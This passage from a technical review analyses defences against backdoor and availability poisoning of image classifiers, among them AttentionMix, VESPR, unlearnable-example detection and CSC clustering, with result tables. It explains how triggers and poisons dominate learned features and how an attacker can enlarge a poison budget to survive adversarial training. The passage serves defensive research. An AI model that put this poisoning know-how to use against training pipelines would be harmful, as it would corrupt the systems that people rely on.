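Suppose x₁ shows a cat, x₂ shows a dog, and each attention map has sixteen equal cells. Four cells of the cat's map pass the threshold, so the region covers a quarter of the picture. Their values add up to 3.6 and those of the other twelve to 0.4, so w₁ = 3.6 / 4.0 = 0.9. In the dog's map, the same four cells add up to 1.2 out of 4.0, so w₂ = 0.3. This gives λ₂ = 0.75 and λ₃ = 0.25. Three quarters of the new picture are unchanged from x₁, and the remaining quarter is 75% cat and 25% dog. The label is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 77.5% cat and 22.5% dog.

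CutMix, an older method, pastes a patch from one picture into another and weights their labels by area. If the patch covered the same quarter, the label would be 75% cat, even though the patch would hide the region that produces nine tenths of the network's response to the cat.

The designers' example also mixes a cat with a dog, but the region holds 87% of the attention on the cat, and the blend inside it is about 55% cat and 45% dog. With a threshold as low as 0.1, the region can cover much of the picture, and AttentionMix can then come close to an even blend of two photographs.

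AttentionMix is an odd kind of enhancement because it makes the attended region fainter, whether that region contains the object or the trigger. Its designers expect that fading the object will push the network to learn a wider range of features. In the two-feature example, fading the trigger would reduce the planted signal rather than make the main feature more reliable.

### Results and later tests

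The designers tested the whole defence on CIFAR-10 and on 12 ImageNet classes with 12,480 training pictures, using ResNet-18 for both networks. They usually poisoned 10% of the pictures. On CIFAR-10, BadNets put a 2-by-2 square in the upper left corner. Blend overlaid a faint Hello Kitty picture, SIG added faint stripes, and WaNet slightly warped the image. Dynamic generated a different trigger for each picture. CL, a clean-label attack, put the BadNets square on pictures of the target class that the attack's makers had already altered. The designers used CL at two strengths, CL-16 and CL-32.

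Without a defence, the CIFAR-10 attacks succeeded at least about 95% of the time, except SIG, which succeeded 65% of the time. With the defence, none succeeded more than 1.2% of the time, and test accuracy stayed between 93.9% and 94.4%, at most about one percentage point lower than without it. On the ImageNet classes, the highest attack success rate with the defence was 1.9%. The defence also worked against most attacks when the designers poisoned up to half of the CIFAR-10 pictures, probably because more poison gives the Victim more examples of the trigger.

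Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) later repeated some of these tests in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, using CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning and five random seeds. With the defence, attack success averaged about 1% for BadNets, Blend and WaNet, but 57% for a low-frequency trigger and 96% for Adaptive Blend, whose poisoned pictures are harder to separate from clean ones. The Dynamic attack averaged 13.9%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Four runs near 1% and one near 65% would produce almost exactly these figures, so the defence probably failed in one run and worked in the others.

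Zhao and Wressnegger also measured how much the defence reduces accuracy on clean data, which *The Victim and The Beneficiary* does not report. Accuracy fell by half a point on CIFAR-10, 3.4 points on Tiny-ImageNet and 5.9 points on a collection of traffic signs. With a smaller network, the loss on CIFAR-10 was larger too. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, found that accuracy fell from 91.2% to 84.4% on clean pictures. Attack success averaged 9.9% over ten attacks. They attribute the lost accuracy to the sorting, which marks some pictures as suspicious even when none are poisoned. Three of them had also designed the original defence, so their only obvious reason to make it look bad was that they were now proposing a replacement.

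### Comparing AttentionMix with other ways of mixing

The results above reflect the sorting, relabelling and label adjustment as well as the mixing. To isolate the effect of the mixing, the designers replaced only AttentionMix with each of three other augmentations. Mixup blends two whole images, CutMix pastes a random patch, and Attentive CutMix pastes the region with the strongest attention. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

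| Augmentation | BadNets | Blend | Dynamic | WaNet | CL-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.27% | 3.49% | 42.10% | 42.10% | 20.03% |
| CutMix | 0.40% | 1.07% | 53.23% | 53.23% | 1.16% |
| Attentive CutMix | 0.40% | 4.62% | 13.38% | 13.88% | 2.97% |
| AttentionMix | 0.62% | 0.63% | 1.13% | 0.54% | 1.01% |

CutMix and Attentive CutMix both paste image regions, so comparing them comes fairly close to testing the choice of region. Using the attended region lowers attack success on Dynamic and WaNet but raises it on Blend and CL-16. Mixup and AttentionMix both blend images, and AttentionMix does better on every attack except BadNets. However, AttentionMix also sets the proportions and the label differently, so the choice of region may not explain all of the improvement.

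The Dynamic and WaNet columns, where AttentionMix has its clearest advantage, are the least trustworthy. For Mixup and CutMix, both the attack success rates and the test accuracies match across the two columns to the second decimal place. For Attentive CutMix, the accuracies match and the attack success rates differ by a single digit. Two attacks this different are very unlikely to produce the same numbers, so somebody probably copied one column into the other. If so, the other methods' results on one of the two attacks are missing, and it is unclear which.

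Chance could also explain part of the gap. The designers don't report how much their results vary across repeated runs, and Zhao and Wressnegger's results for Dynamic suggest that one unlucky seed can raise attack success from about 1% to about 65%. Repeating the comparison with several seeds would help show whether the gap is due to chance. Another useful test would be a version of AttentionMix that takes its region from an unrelated image's attention map. If that version worked as well, the location of the attention would not matter.

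Another experiment adds the parts of the defence one at a time. With sorting alone, attack success was 77% for Blend, 91% for WaNet and 93% for Dynamic. AttentionMix reduced these to 1.4%, 25% and 50%. Relabelling and label adjustment then brought WaNet and Dynamic down to about 1%. The supplement to *The Victim and The Beneficiary* gives higher attack success after the 100 epochs of training on credible pictures with AttentionMix, at 75% for WaNet and 76% for Dynamic. The figures may come from different lengths of training, but the paper does not explain the difference.

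Adding AttentionMix to the sorting also lowered test accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points, though semi-supervised training then raised accuracy above the level with sorting alone for all five attacks. The initial loss is easier to explain if AttentionMix blurs the object than if it strengthens main features.

Raising the threshold for the activation region from 0.1 to 0.5, which limits the mixing to the pixels with the strongest attention, hardly changed attack success. On CIFAR-10, accuracy began to fall at a threshold of 0.2 under BadNets and 0.3 under Blend, because a few scattered pixels carried part of a label without showing anything recognisable. More precise targeting brought no visible benefit, though attack success was already very low in these tests.

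### Does attention find the object or the trigger?

AttentionMix works as its designers intend only if attention falls on the trigger in poisoned images. They state that a poisoned network focuses on the trigger, but they do not compare the attention maps with the known trigger positions. They also do not say which of the two networks produces the maps. Their reference to a "poisoned network" suggests the Victim, because the Beneficiary is supposed to stay clean.

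If the Victim supplies the maps, they may miss the triggers in the poisoned pictures that reach AttentionMix. The sorting counts a picture as credible when the Victim's prediction for it has low confidence, so the poisoned pictures that get through are those whose triggers the Victim has learned least well. If the Beneficiary supplies the maps, its attention should move to the trigger only once it has begun to learn the backdoor. The mixing would then start late, but it would weaken whatever pattern the network was starting to rely on.

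Zhu and colleagues provide some indirect support for the idea that attention focuses on triggers. They add a short branch that runs from the input to the classifier alongside the main network, let it learn the backdoor during training, and then delete it. They include an attention module in the branch because they argue that attention quickly settles on trigger patterns, which look alike and predict the label. In their tests, a short branch learned backdoors faster than the main network. But this may be because the branch was simple, and they measured how well it learned the backdoor, not where its attention fell.

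The Blend and SIG triggers cover the whole image, and WaNet warps all of it, so no attention map can single out the affected region. If AttentionMix does outperform the other augmentations on WaNet, it must be for some reason other than locating the trigger. Mixing images almost evenly over a large area might be enough, since that would disturb a warp or a faint overlay wherever the model attended.

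Even when the attention map covers a trigger, AttentionMix may only fade it. If the four cells in the worked example had contained a trigger instead of a cat, the trigger would have kept 75% of its strength, and the label would still have been 77.5% target class. The trigger keeps at least half its strength whenever the second picture's share of attention in that region is no larger than the poisoned picture's. A network could still learn to connect the faded pattern with the target class, and the attacker will later use the trigger at full strength.

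An attention map from a network trained on poisoned data is therefore an unreliable guide to main features. It may mark the cat in one picture and the trigger in the next, and a defender cannot tell which from the map alone. Sharpening or brightening the attended regions would risk strengthening the trigger. AttentionMix avoids this risk by weakening whatever the map marks. The maps would be even less useful against availability poisoning, which *The Victim and The Beneficiary* does not test, because the network would have learned the shortcut.

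## VESPR: augmentation that favours genuine image features

VESPR defends against availability poisoning, whereas AttentionMix defends against backdoors, and it needs no attention map. It finds the small changes to a picture that most disrupt a classifier trained on the poisoned set, then trains a network to represent the picture the same way with and without them. If the classifier relies on the shortcut, these changes should mainly disturb that shortcut. *Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, whose name stands for Vulnerability Exploitation of Supervised Poisoning for Robust SSL. SSL is self-supervised learning, or learning from pictures without their labels.

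### Learning to tell pictures apart

Self-supervised learning by instance discrimination treats every picture as a class of its own. The training program makes two views of each picture by cropping, flipping, blurring and recolouring it at random. An encoder network turns each view into a list of numbers called a representation, and a smaller network, the projector, turns that into another list, z. Two views of the same picture should have similar lists, and views of different pictures should not. SimCLR, the version that Styborski and colleagues mostly use, minimises the contrastive loss

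L_CL = −log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ_k exp(s(z, z_k)/τ) ) ].

Here z⁺ comes from the other view of the same picture and each z_k from a different picture. The cosine similarity s runs from −1 to 1. Styborski and colleagues set the temperature τ to 0.2, so if z⁺ is 0.8 more similar to z than some z_k is, it gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of that z_k. After this training, the developer usually freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on its representations, this time with labels, a step called a linear probe.

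Availability poisons link a pattern to a label, but the contrastive loss doesn't use labels. If two bird pictures carry the same pattern, the network must use other features to tell them apart, and the random augmentations may also damage the pattern. He, Zha and Katabi (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*. SimCLR and two similar methods still learned useful features from a poisoned set that ruined supervised training. They concluded that a defender could evade all earlier attacks by using contrastive learning, but not their own attack, contrastive poisoning, which adjusts the pixels to lower the contrastive loss itself. It cut SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.8% to 44.9%.

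### A harder test on ImageNet-100

Styborski and colleagues tested SimCLR against seven poisons on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, which has 100 ImageNet classes and 130,000 training images, all larger than CIFAR-10's. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR averaged 81.0% accuracy across the poisons, compared with 90.6% after training on clean data. On ImageNet-100, it averaged 46.1%, compared with 71.0%. They conclude that the encoder learns poison information alongside genuine features because the contrastive loss does not distinguish the two.

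The most convincing evidence comes from CUDA, an attack that blurs the pictures of each class with a different random filter. Cropping, flipping and recolouring leave the blur in place. CUDA reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 66.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on ImageNet-100.

The averages exaggerate the difference between the two datasets. Three of the poisons take so long to compute on large pictures that Styborski and colleagues made only 26,000 poisoned ImageNet-100 pictures for each, a fifth of the full set, but they compare the results with clean training on all 130,000. One of the three, contrastive poisoning, hardly affects ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10 (93.6% against 93.9%), yet supervised accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 77.7% to 57.5%. Most of that drop probably comes from having fewer pictures. The difference between the datasets is still real, because the four poisons that covered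 the full set all reduced SimCLR's accuracy more on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10.

The results for contrastive poisoning are hard to reconcile. On ImageNet-100, He and colleagues found that SimCLR kept 48.2% accuracy, whereas Styborski and colleagues found 14.8%. The smaller training set may explain part of this gap. He and colleagues also trained the final linear classifier on clean pictures, while Styborski and colleagues trained it on poisoned ones, so the poison could damage the classifier as well. But on CIFAR-10, He and colleagues found the lower accuracy, 44.9% against 73.1%, and neither difference explains that.

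Batch size might be another reason why SimCLR does worse on ImageNet-100. According to the supplement by Styborski and colleagues, each batch contained 512 pictures on CIFAR-10 and 128 on ImageNet-100. An encoder that used only the class of a view could narrow down the matching picture to about 52 of 512 on CIFAR-10, but to two or three of 128 on ImageNet-100. A pattern that marks the class is therefore much more useful for telling pictures apart on ImageNet-100. Batch size can't be the whole explanation, though, because SimSiam and BYOL, which don't compare a picture with others, reached only 27.6% and 31.4% against CUDA.

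The random changes also contribute more than is usually recognised. Across the six poisons designed for supervised learning, ordinary supervised training averaged 15.4% on ImageNet-100. Adding SimCLR's random changes raised this to 38.4%, and switching to SimCLR raised it to 51.3%. The changes therefore account for nearly two thirds of the gain, though Styborski and colleagues are right that they don't explain all of it.

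### Noise from a classifier that falls for the poison

VESPR combines supervised and self-supervised learning in one network. A ResNet-18 encoder, f, feeds both a projector, g, and a classification head, c, which is a single linear layer. For each batch, the training program does the following:

1. It makes two random views of each picture, x and x⁺.
2. It looks for the noise δ that most increases the classification loss on x, changing no pixel by more than 4/255. It starts from random noise and takes ten steps of 0.6/255.
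3. It adds the noise to x and leaves x⁺ as it was.
4. It computes the contrastive loss between the two views and the classification loss on the noisy one, then updates the encoder, projector and head together.

With CE for the classification loss, y for the label and x⁻ for views of other pictures, the noise is

δ* = argmax CE(c(f(x + δ)), y), subject to |δ| ≤ 4/255 at every pixel,

and the network minimises

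L = α L_CL(g(f(x + δ*)), g(f(x⁺)), g(f(x⁻))) + β CE(c(f(x + δ*)), y).

Styborski and colleagues set both α and β to 0.5. At test time, they use the classification head and add no noise.

The noise should weaken the shortcut more than the object because the shortcut consists of small changes. If a poison shifts every pixel by 8/255, the noise can cancel up to half of that shift. If a wing is 80 brightness steps darker than the sky, the noise can reduce that contrast by only a tenth, by shifting the wing and the sky four steps each. In the two-feature example, halving the planted signal raised accuracy from 68.6% to 81.4%.

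The contrastive loss also encourages the encoder to ignore whatever the noise disrupts, because the encoder has to produce similar representations of a view with a disrupted shortcut and a view with an intact one. This may be why VESPR helps against CUDA, whose blur can change pixels by far more than 4/255.

VESPR computes the noise from the head it is training, although the method's name suggests a classifier that stays poisoned. As the head learns to withstand the noise, it should rely less on the shortcut, so later noise should fall increasingly on main features. Dang and colleagues avoid this by first training a separate network on the shortcut. Styborski and colleagues don't measure which features the noise disturbs as training proceeds.

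### Accuracy and cost

The table gives test accuracy on ImageNet-100. An asterisk marks the poisons with only 26,000 training pictures. The adversarial poison uses adversarial examples as training pictures. The linearly separable patterns are those of Yu and colleagues at twice the usual budget, and the one-pixel shortcut changes the same pixel in every picture of a class. The column "SSL + supervised" is VESPR without the noise.

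| Training data | Supervised | Adversarial training | SSL (SimCLR) | SSL + supervised | VESPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.7% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 79.7% | 74.8% |
| Adversarial poison* | 8.2% | 42.9% | 41.8% | 28.8% | 48.7% |
| Contrastive poisoning* | 57.5% | 48.8% | 14.8% | 58.4% | 54.4% |
| CUDA | 6.1% | 36.3% | 26.1% | 21.8% | 45.2% |
| Linearly separable patterns | 6.6% | 28.9% | 62.1% | 52.4% | 56.3% |
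| One-pixel shortcut | 51.0% | 52.6% | 62.2% | 70.1% | 63.3% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 14.2% | 57.3% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 70.4% |
| Error-minimising noise* | 6.3% | 43.3% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 49.3% |
| Worst poison | 6.1% | 28.9% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 45.2% |
| Average over poisons | 21.4% | 44.3% | 46.1% | 51.2% | 55.4% |

VESPR's main advantage is its worst-case performance, which Styborski and colleagues argue matters most because an attacker will choose whichever poison works best against current defences. They also tested four defences that only alter the training pictures: Cutout, Mixup, CutMix and Image Shortcut Squeezing, which turns pictures grey and compresses them. The best of these averaged 39.7%, and all four fell below 6% against at least one poison.

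On CIFAR-10, VESPR averaged 86.7% accuracy, with a worst case of 80.3% against CUDA. SimCLR came second among the defences in the main comparison, with an average of 81.0% and a worst case of 66.6%. But combined training without the noise averaged 85.7% and beat VESPR on five of the seven poisons, so the noise helped only against CUDA and the adversarial poison.

On clean data, VESPR lost 2.8 percentage points compared with ordinary supervised training on ImageNet-100 and 4.5 points on CIFAR-10. Compared with combined training without the noise, it lost about five points on both. Adversarial training lost more on ImageNet-100, at nearly eight points.

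Styborski and colleagues don't report training times, but they can be roughly compared by counting passes through the network. For each picture, VESPR takes ten forward and backward passes to find the noise and two more to train on the two views, whereas ordinary supervised training takes one. VESPR also ran for 200 epochs on ImageNet-100 and 400 on CIFAR-10, while their supervised networks ran for 100. VESPR therefore needs roughly 24 times as much computation on ImageNet-100 and 48 times as much on CIFAR-10.

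The results depend little on the details of the self-supervised part. In the supplement, Styborski and colleagues replaced SimCLR with three other methods and got averages between 54.0% and 55.1%. With BYOL, accuracy against CUDA rose to 50.1%. Changing the weight of the contrastive loss also made little difference, though very high weights often lowered accuracy slightly. The researchers don't report variation between repeated runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

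### Stronger main features or a damaged poison?

How much the noise helps depends on its direction. When Styborski and colleagues used random noise, average accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose only from 51.2% to 52.3%. Noise that maximised the contrastive loss gave 53.3%, and noise that maximised the classification loss, as in VESPR, gave 55.4%. Most of the difference between the last two comes from CUDA, where accuracy rose from 36.6% to 45.2%. This fits the idea that a classifier's mistakes reveal where the poison is.

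It also suggests that VESPR works mainly by weakening the shortcut. The results without poison support this, because accuracy on clean data falls by almost five points, when it should hold steady or rise if the noise made main features stronger in absolute terms. The noise also lowers accuracy on ImageNet-100 by four to seven points for the one-pixel shortcut, contrastive poisoning and error-minimising noise. It probably weakens both the object and the shortcut, and helps the defender when it weakens the shortcut more.

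Styborski and colleagues offer as evidence that VESPR learns genuine features the rise in average cosine similarity between the representations of a clean image and its poisoned copy, from 0.83 without VESPR's noise to 0.91 with it. However, similarity can also be high when the representations capture little detail. Self-supervised learning with noise from the contrastive loss reached 0.97, yet its accuracy averaged only 44.8%. A measure of how many independent features the encoder uses fell slightly with VESPR's noise, from 34.1 to 30.3, which is also evidence against a richer representation of the object.

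Two tests in the supplement suggest that the poison's effect survives in VESPR's representation. In one, Styborski and colleagues froze VESPR's encoder and trained a new linear classifier on the poisoned pictures. Accuracy against CUDA dropped from 45.2% to 20.5%, below SimCLR's 26.1%. In the other, they gave each clean picture the most common label among the 20 most similar pictures in a sample of poisoned ones. This reached 41.3% against CUDA, twice the 20.7% reached without VESPR's noise. Together these results suggest that main features dominate when all the numbers in the representation count, but that enough of the shortcut survives for a new classifier to learn it, which makes the enhancement relative and fragile.

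The first test also changes the comparison with plain self-supervised learning. With a new classifier trained on poisoned pictures, which is how Styborski and colleagues evaluate SimCLR, VESPR's encoder averages 46.4% over the seven poisons and SimCLR's 46.1%. The new classifier lowers VESPR's accuracy by five points even on clean data, so the poison doesn't cause the whole drop. Still, much of VESPR's nine-point lead seems to come from training the classification head with the noise rather than from a better encoder.

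One experiment that would help settle the matter is to freeze the encoders trained with and without the noise, then fit a new linear classifier to each using clean images. If VESPR's encoder did better, its main features would be more useful in their own right. If the two did equally well, VESPR's advantage would come from its original head relying less on the poison.

Changing the source of the noise would test the cause more directly. A classifier trained only on poison patterns laid over plain grey would learn no features of birds or ships, so its noise would mainly disturb the poison. A classifier trained on clean pictures would produce noise that targets the objects. If only the first kind of noise reproduced VESPR's gain, damage to the poison would be the better explanation. CUDA would need a different version of the test because blurring plain grey leaves no pattern, but a classifier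 could learn CUDA's filters from blurred random textures.

### Where VESPR stands in 2026

No independent group seems to have published a retest of VESPR, and no paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to claim to beat it in a direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues discuss compression, purification and changes to the training objective as ways of learning from unlearnable examples, but not VESPR. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) tests nine other defences on CIFAR-10 and reports that Image Shortcut Squeezing recovered more than 80% accuracy against every attack it tested. If so, a defender working with small images may get close to VESPR's accuracy with much less computation. This can't hold for every attack, because Styborski and colleagues measured only 21.9% accuracy for Image Shortcut Squeezing against CUDA.

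The same 2026 paper finds that attacks built to resist adversarial training work only while the defender's noise budget is less than half the poison's. VESPR's budget of 4/255 is exactly half the usual poison budget of 8/255. A larger budget might therefore protect it better against such attacks, although it would probably reduce accuracy on clean data further.

VESPR's lead on larger pictures is also less secure than it looks in the table, because the comparison includes no purification defence. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) describes such a defence, which separates the poison from the picture in two stages, and its tests include 100 ImageNet classes. Nobody seems to have run the two methods on the same poisoned pictures.

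Newer attacks are a bigger concern. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) targets both of the objectives that VESPR combines. CUDA is the poison that hurts VESPR most on both datasets, and all four of VESPR's designers also worked on a stronger relative of it. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2026), which Zhang and colleagues list as a 2024 conference paper, describes this attack. The attack reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 9.3% on ImageNet-100 and 43.2% on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training reached only 22.1% and 32.2%. Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested it against five defences and self-supervised learning, but not against VESPR, so VESPR's worst case of 45.2% on ImageNet-100 may already be out of date.

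## Attacks that strengthen the poison or weaken the main features

CUDA probably harms VESPR more than other poisons do because its blur both marks the class and damages the object. Even when a poison leaves the object nearly intact, its pattern competes with the object, because the model can reduce its loss by learning either one. As in the two-feature example, the outcome depends on how reliable each cue is relative to the other, so an attacker can strengthen the pattern, weaken the object or do both.

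### Recognising the poison without the picture

In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) measured how completely the planted pattern can override a picture's main features. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures poisoned in seven ways. Some of the poisons give every picture in a class the same pattern, either random or made of 4 or 16 uniform blocks. Error-minimising noise is computed either for each picture or for each class, which gives two more poisons. NTGA computes its noise from a mathematical approximation of very wide networks, and autoregressive noise sets each pixel from its neighbours by a fixed rule.

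They then gave each network only the noise from the test pictures. In another test, they added the noise made for a picture of one class to a picture of a different class. The third column below shows how often the network chose the class of the noise. For the last column, they added random disturbances of up to 32/255, four times the usual poison budget, to the noise alone.

| Poison | Clean test pictures | Noise alone | Noise on another class's picture | Noise with random disturbance |
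|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern per class | 10.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 32.2% |
| 4 blocks | 17.2% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| 16 blocks | 15.3% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Error-minimising, per picture | 10.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 89.4% |
| Error-minimising, per class | 9.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| NTGA | 10.1% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 15.2% |
| Autoregressive | 13.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 12.7% |

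Swapping the noise between classes gives the clearest evidence that the networks relied on the noise. During training, the object and the noise always belonged to the same class, so a network could have learned both. When the noise came from a different class, the networks predicted the object's class in less than 0.2% of cases for every poison, classifying a picture of a ship with a bird's noise, for example, as a bird.

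A pattern can dominate an undisturbed picture and still be fragile, as the last column shows. The random disturbance nearly stops autoregressive noise and NTGA from working but barely weakens the block patterns. Adding random noise would therefore work well against only some of these attacks, and it would also damage the objects.

These tests confirm that a network trained on a fully poisoned set cannot be used to identify the main features, so the second of the four assumptions fails. The tests don't show whether stronger objects would have changed the outcome, because Zhu, Yu and Gao did not strengthen any.

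The defender may not notice the problem. A developer often sets aside part of the training data for validation, and if that part is poisoned too, the network scores nearly 100% on it. On CIFAR-10 such a score should raise suspicion, since ResNet-18 normally reaches about 95%, but on an unfamiliar dataset it would look like a success.

### How a faint pattern adds up

Yu, Zhang and colleagues had already found in 2021 that a linear model can sort the noise of several attacks by class. Zhu, Yu and Gao prove something similar for the poisoned pictures themselves, in the case where each class has its own random pattern. The pattern v raises or lowers each of the picture's d pixel values by ε. A linear rule can then multiply the picture by each class's pattern, value by value, add up the products and choose the class with the highest total. For a picture x from class y, the total for class k is

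⟨v_k, x + v_y⟩ = ⟨v_k, x⟩ + ⟨v_k, v_y⟩.

When k is the right class, the second term is dε², because every product in it is positive. For the other classes, the products have random signs and nearly cancel. The products of the pattern with the object also mostly cancel. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the second term is about 3.0, although each value contributes only about 0.001. A person doesn't see the pattern because no pixel changes much, but the linear rule adds up thousands of small positive products.

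The theorem puts the probability that this rule sorts all N training pictures in C classes correctly at no less than

1 − NC(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32)).

For CIFAR-10, the bound is far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With the same number of pictures and classes, the bound becomes useful only when the pictures are about 290 pixels square. In practice, the rule correctly sorted 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures. The formula still shows that larger pictures help the attacker, because an equally faint pattern can accumulate over more values. This may be another reason self-supervised learning resisted poison less well on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10.

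Even a much smaller budget strengthens the poison relative to the main features. A linear model fitted to clean CIFAR-10 classified 46.5% of its training pictures correctly. When it was fitted to the same pictures with error-minimising noise of just 1/255 added, the share rose to 76.6%, and at 4/255 it reached 99.9%.

Some poisons are not simple in this sense. A linear model did no better on pictures with autoregressive noise (47.0%) than on clean ones. A network with one hidden layer, however, fitted 96.8% of the noisy pictures and 57.3% of the clean ones. Neither model did noticeably better on data with contrastive poisoning than on clean data. A defender who looks only for linear shortcuts would miss both attacks.

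### Patterns that win the race

The order in which a network learns its features also favours the poison. Zhu, Yu and Gao trained a ResNet-18 on images poisoned with error-minimising noise. At the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, the network ended with 10.1% test accuracy. When they tried smaller learning rates, the highest test accuracy at any point in any run was 40.8%, and for autoregressive noise it was 65.7%. They conclude that the networks learn something useful about the objects, then quickly forget it.

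"Forget" may be too strong a word. Test accuracy can also fall because the final layer gives the noise more weight, while the features that describe the object remain in earlier layers. Training a linear classifier at each epoch on the frozen network's features for clean pictures would help distinguish these two explanations.

Zhu, Yu and Gao used clean test pictures to find the peak. A defender with only poisoned data would struggle to know when to stop, because accuracy on that data climbs almost at once to 100% and stays there. Changing the network sometimes helps more than stopping early. In DenseNet-121, each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. At the usual learning rate, it ended at 82.5% accuracy against autoregressive noise, compared with 17.2% for ResNet-18. However, both ended near 10% against error-minimising noise computed for each picture.

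Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, made a more direct comparison by mixing poisoned and clean pictures in equal numbers. They trained a classifier on a random half of the mixture and tested it on the other half after every epoch. With error-minimising noise and the one-pixel shortcut, accuracy on unseen poisoned pictures approached 100% within a few epochs, while accuracy on unseen clean pictures rose much more slowly.

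They use this gap to separate clean pictures from poisoned ones. After a short training run, they assume that the pictures the classifier gets wrong are clean and move them into a second set of classes, so CIFAR-10 has 20 classes instead of 10. In the next round, the classifier learns to assign other clean pictures to the new classes too, while poisoned ones stay in the original ten. Each round widens the gap, but after too many rounds, poisoned pictures start to move into the new classes as well.

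On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the pictures poisoned by error-minimising noise, the filter's error rates on poisoned and clean pictures averaged 11.4%. The same average was 38.6% and 49.5% for two detectors designed for backdoors, compared with 50% for random guessing. But the filter works by finding clean pictures, so it can't help when every picture is poisoned.

This kind of head start threatens the fourth assumption, that the learner will rely on the main features once they are stronger. If the noise brings the loss close to zero in the first few epochs, little loss remains to make the network learn the object, even a strengthened one. An enhancement guided by a partly trained network, as in AttentionMix, would take effect only after the poison had gained its advantage. An enhancement applied to the images before training, or built into the network's design, would at least be in place when training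 begins.

### Triggers as dominant features

Backdoors show a similar order. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CSC*, report that poisoned pictures form isolated clusters in a network's internal representation early in training, and they describe the trigger as a dominant feature. The trigger has to predict the target class reliably and override the object when the picture shows something else.

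Their defence, Cluster Segregation Concealment, uses this dominance to find the poison. After each of the first ten epochs, it records the numbers the network computes for every training picture just before the final layer. It compresses them with t-SNE, which places similar lists of numbers close together on a map, and groups the points that form dense clusters. It treats the pictures in suspicious clusters as poisoned.

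One version of the rule treats every cluster except the largest as suspicious, while another also requires the cluster to contain either a single class or all of them. Both versions need to be applied early in training, when, according to Shi and colleagues, the clean pictures still mostly sit together in a large group. After enough training, each ordinary class tends to form its own cluster too, and the rule would start to flag clean pictures, such as those of birds.

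In tests against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, at least 98% of the pictures the method flagged were poisoned. It found more than 94% of the poisoned pictures for every attack except Adaptive Blend, where it found 84.6%. Adaptive Blend makes the trigger fainter in training than at test time and does not relabel every picture that carries it. This makes the trigger less dominant and therefore harder to isolate.

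The defence assigns the flagged pictures to a new, eleventh class and retrains only the final layer, keeping the rest of the network fixed. This neither weakens the trigger nor strengthens the object. The network still recognises the trigger, but now links it to a class that means nothing. Across the ten attacks, average attack success fell from 96.6% to 0.02%, while test accuracy fell from 94.7% to 94.4%. With 1% of the pictures poisoned, the results for four of the attacks were about as good.

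An attack success rate near zero only means that the network no longer gives triggered pictures the attacker's label. It may now put a stop sign with a trigger in the eleventh class rather than its own, and Shi and colleagues don't report how often triggered pictures get their true label. In a driver-assistance system, an alarm would be better than reading the stop sign as a speed limit, but worse than recognising it correctly.

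The high test accuracy also shows how backdoors differ from availability poisoning. Because retraining changed only the final layer, the fixed part of the network must have learned good main features alongside the trigger. The trigger competes with the main features mainly in the pictures that carry it, and the many clean pictures force the network to learn the objects anyway. A fully poisoned set has no clean pictures to do this. A defender against a backdoor therefore usually has strong main features already and needs to stop the trigger from overriding them. With a backdoor, the second assumption fails only in the pictures that carry the trigger.

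Zhang, Tang and Li (2023), in *Clean-label poisoning attack with perturbation causing dominant features*, design a perturbation to produce dominant features, as the title indicates, while leaving the labels correct. If this succeeds, it would undermine the second assumption for the poisoned images, and probably the fourth. Any defence that amplified the features with the strongest response would amplify the perturbation first.

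### Outspending the defender

An attacker can also strengthen the poison by using a larger budget. Adversarial training should disrupt a faint pattern, but Zhu, Yu and Gao prove that the attacker can compensate. Suppose a pattern of size ε is enough to make the poisoned pictures linearly separable, and the defender trains against changes of up to η per pixel. The attacker can enlarge the pattern by η at each pixel, keeping its direction there. The defender's change can then cancel at most the extra η, so the original pattern remains.

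A budget of 8/255 came very close to separating CIFAR-10, so by this argument a poison of 16/255 should survive adversarial training at 8/255. Zhu, Yu and Gao note that Wang, Wang and Wang had observed this in 2021. The larger budget also makes the poison pattern more visible.

When the poison stays at 8/255, the defender can recover accuracy by strengthening adversarial training, but only within a fairly narrow range of strengths. Against error-minimising noise, adversarial training at 2/255 left test accuracy at 10.1%. Accuracy reached 69.9% at 4/255 and peaked at 76.5% at 6/255. By 16/255 it had fallen to 61.7%, since changes that large also hide much of what distinguishes the objects. The defender doesn't know the attacker's budget in advance, so choosing the right strength would take luck or some clean test images.

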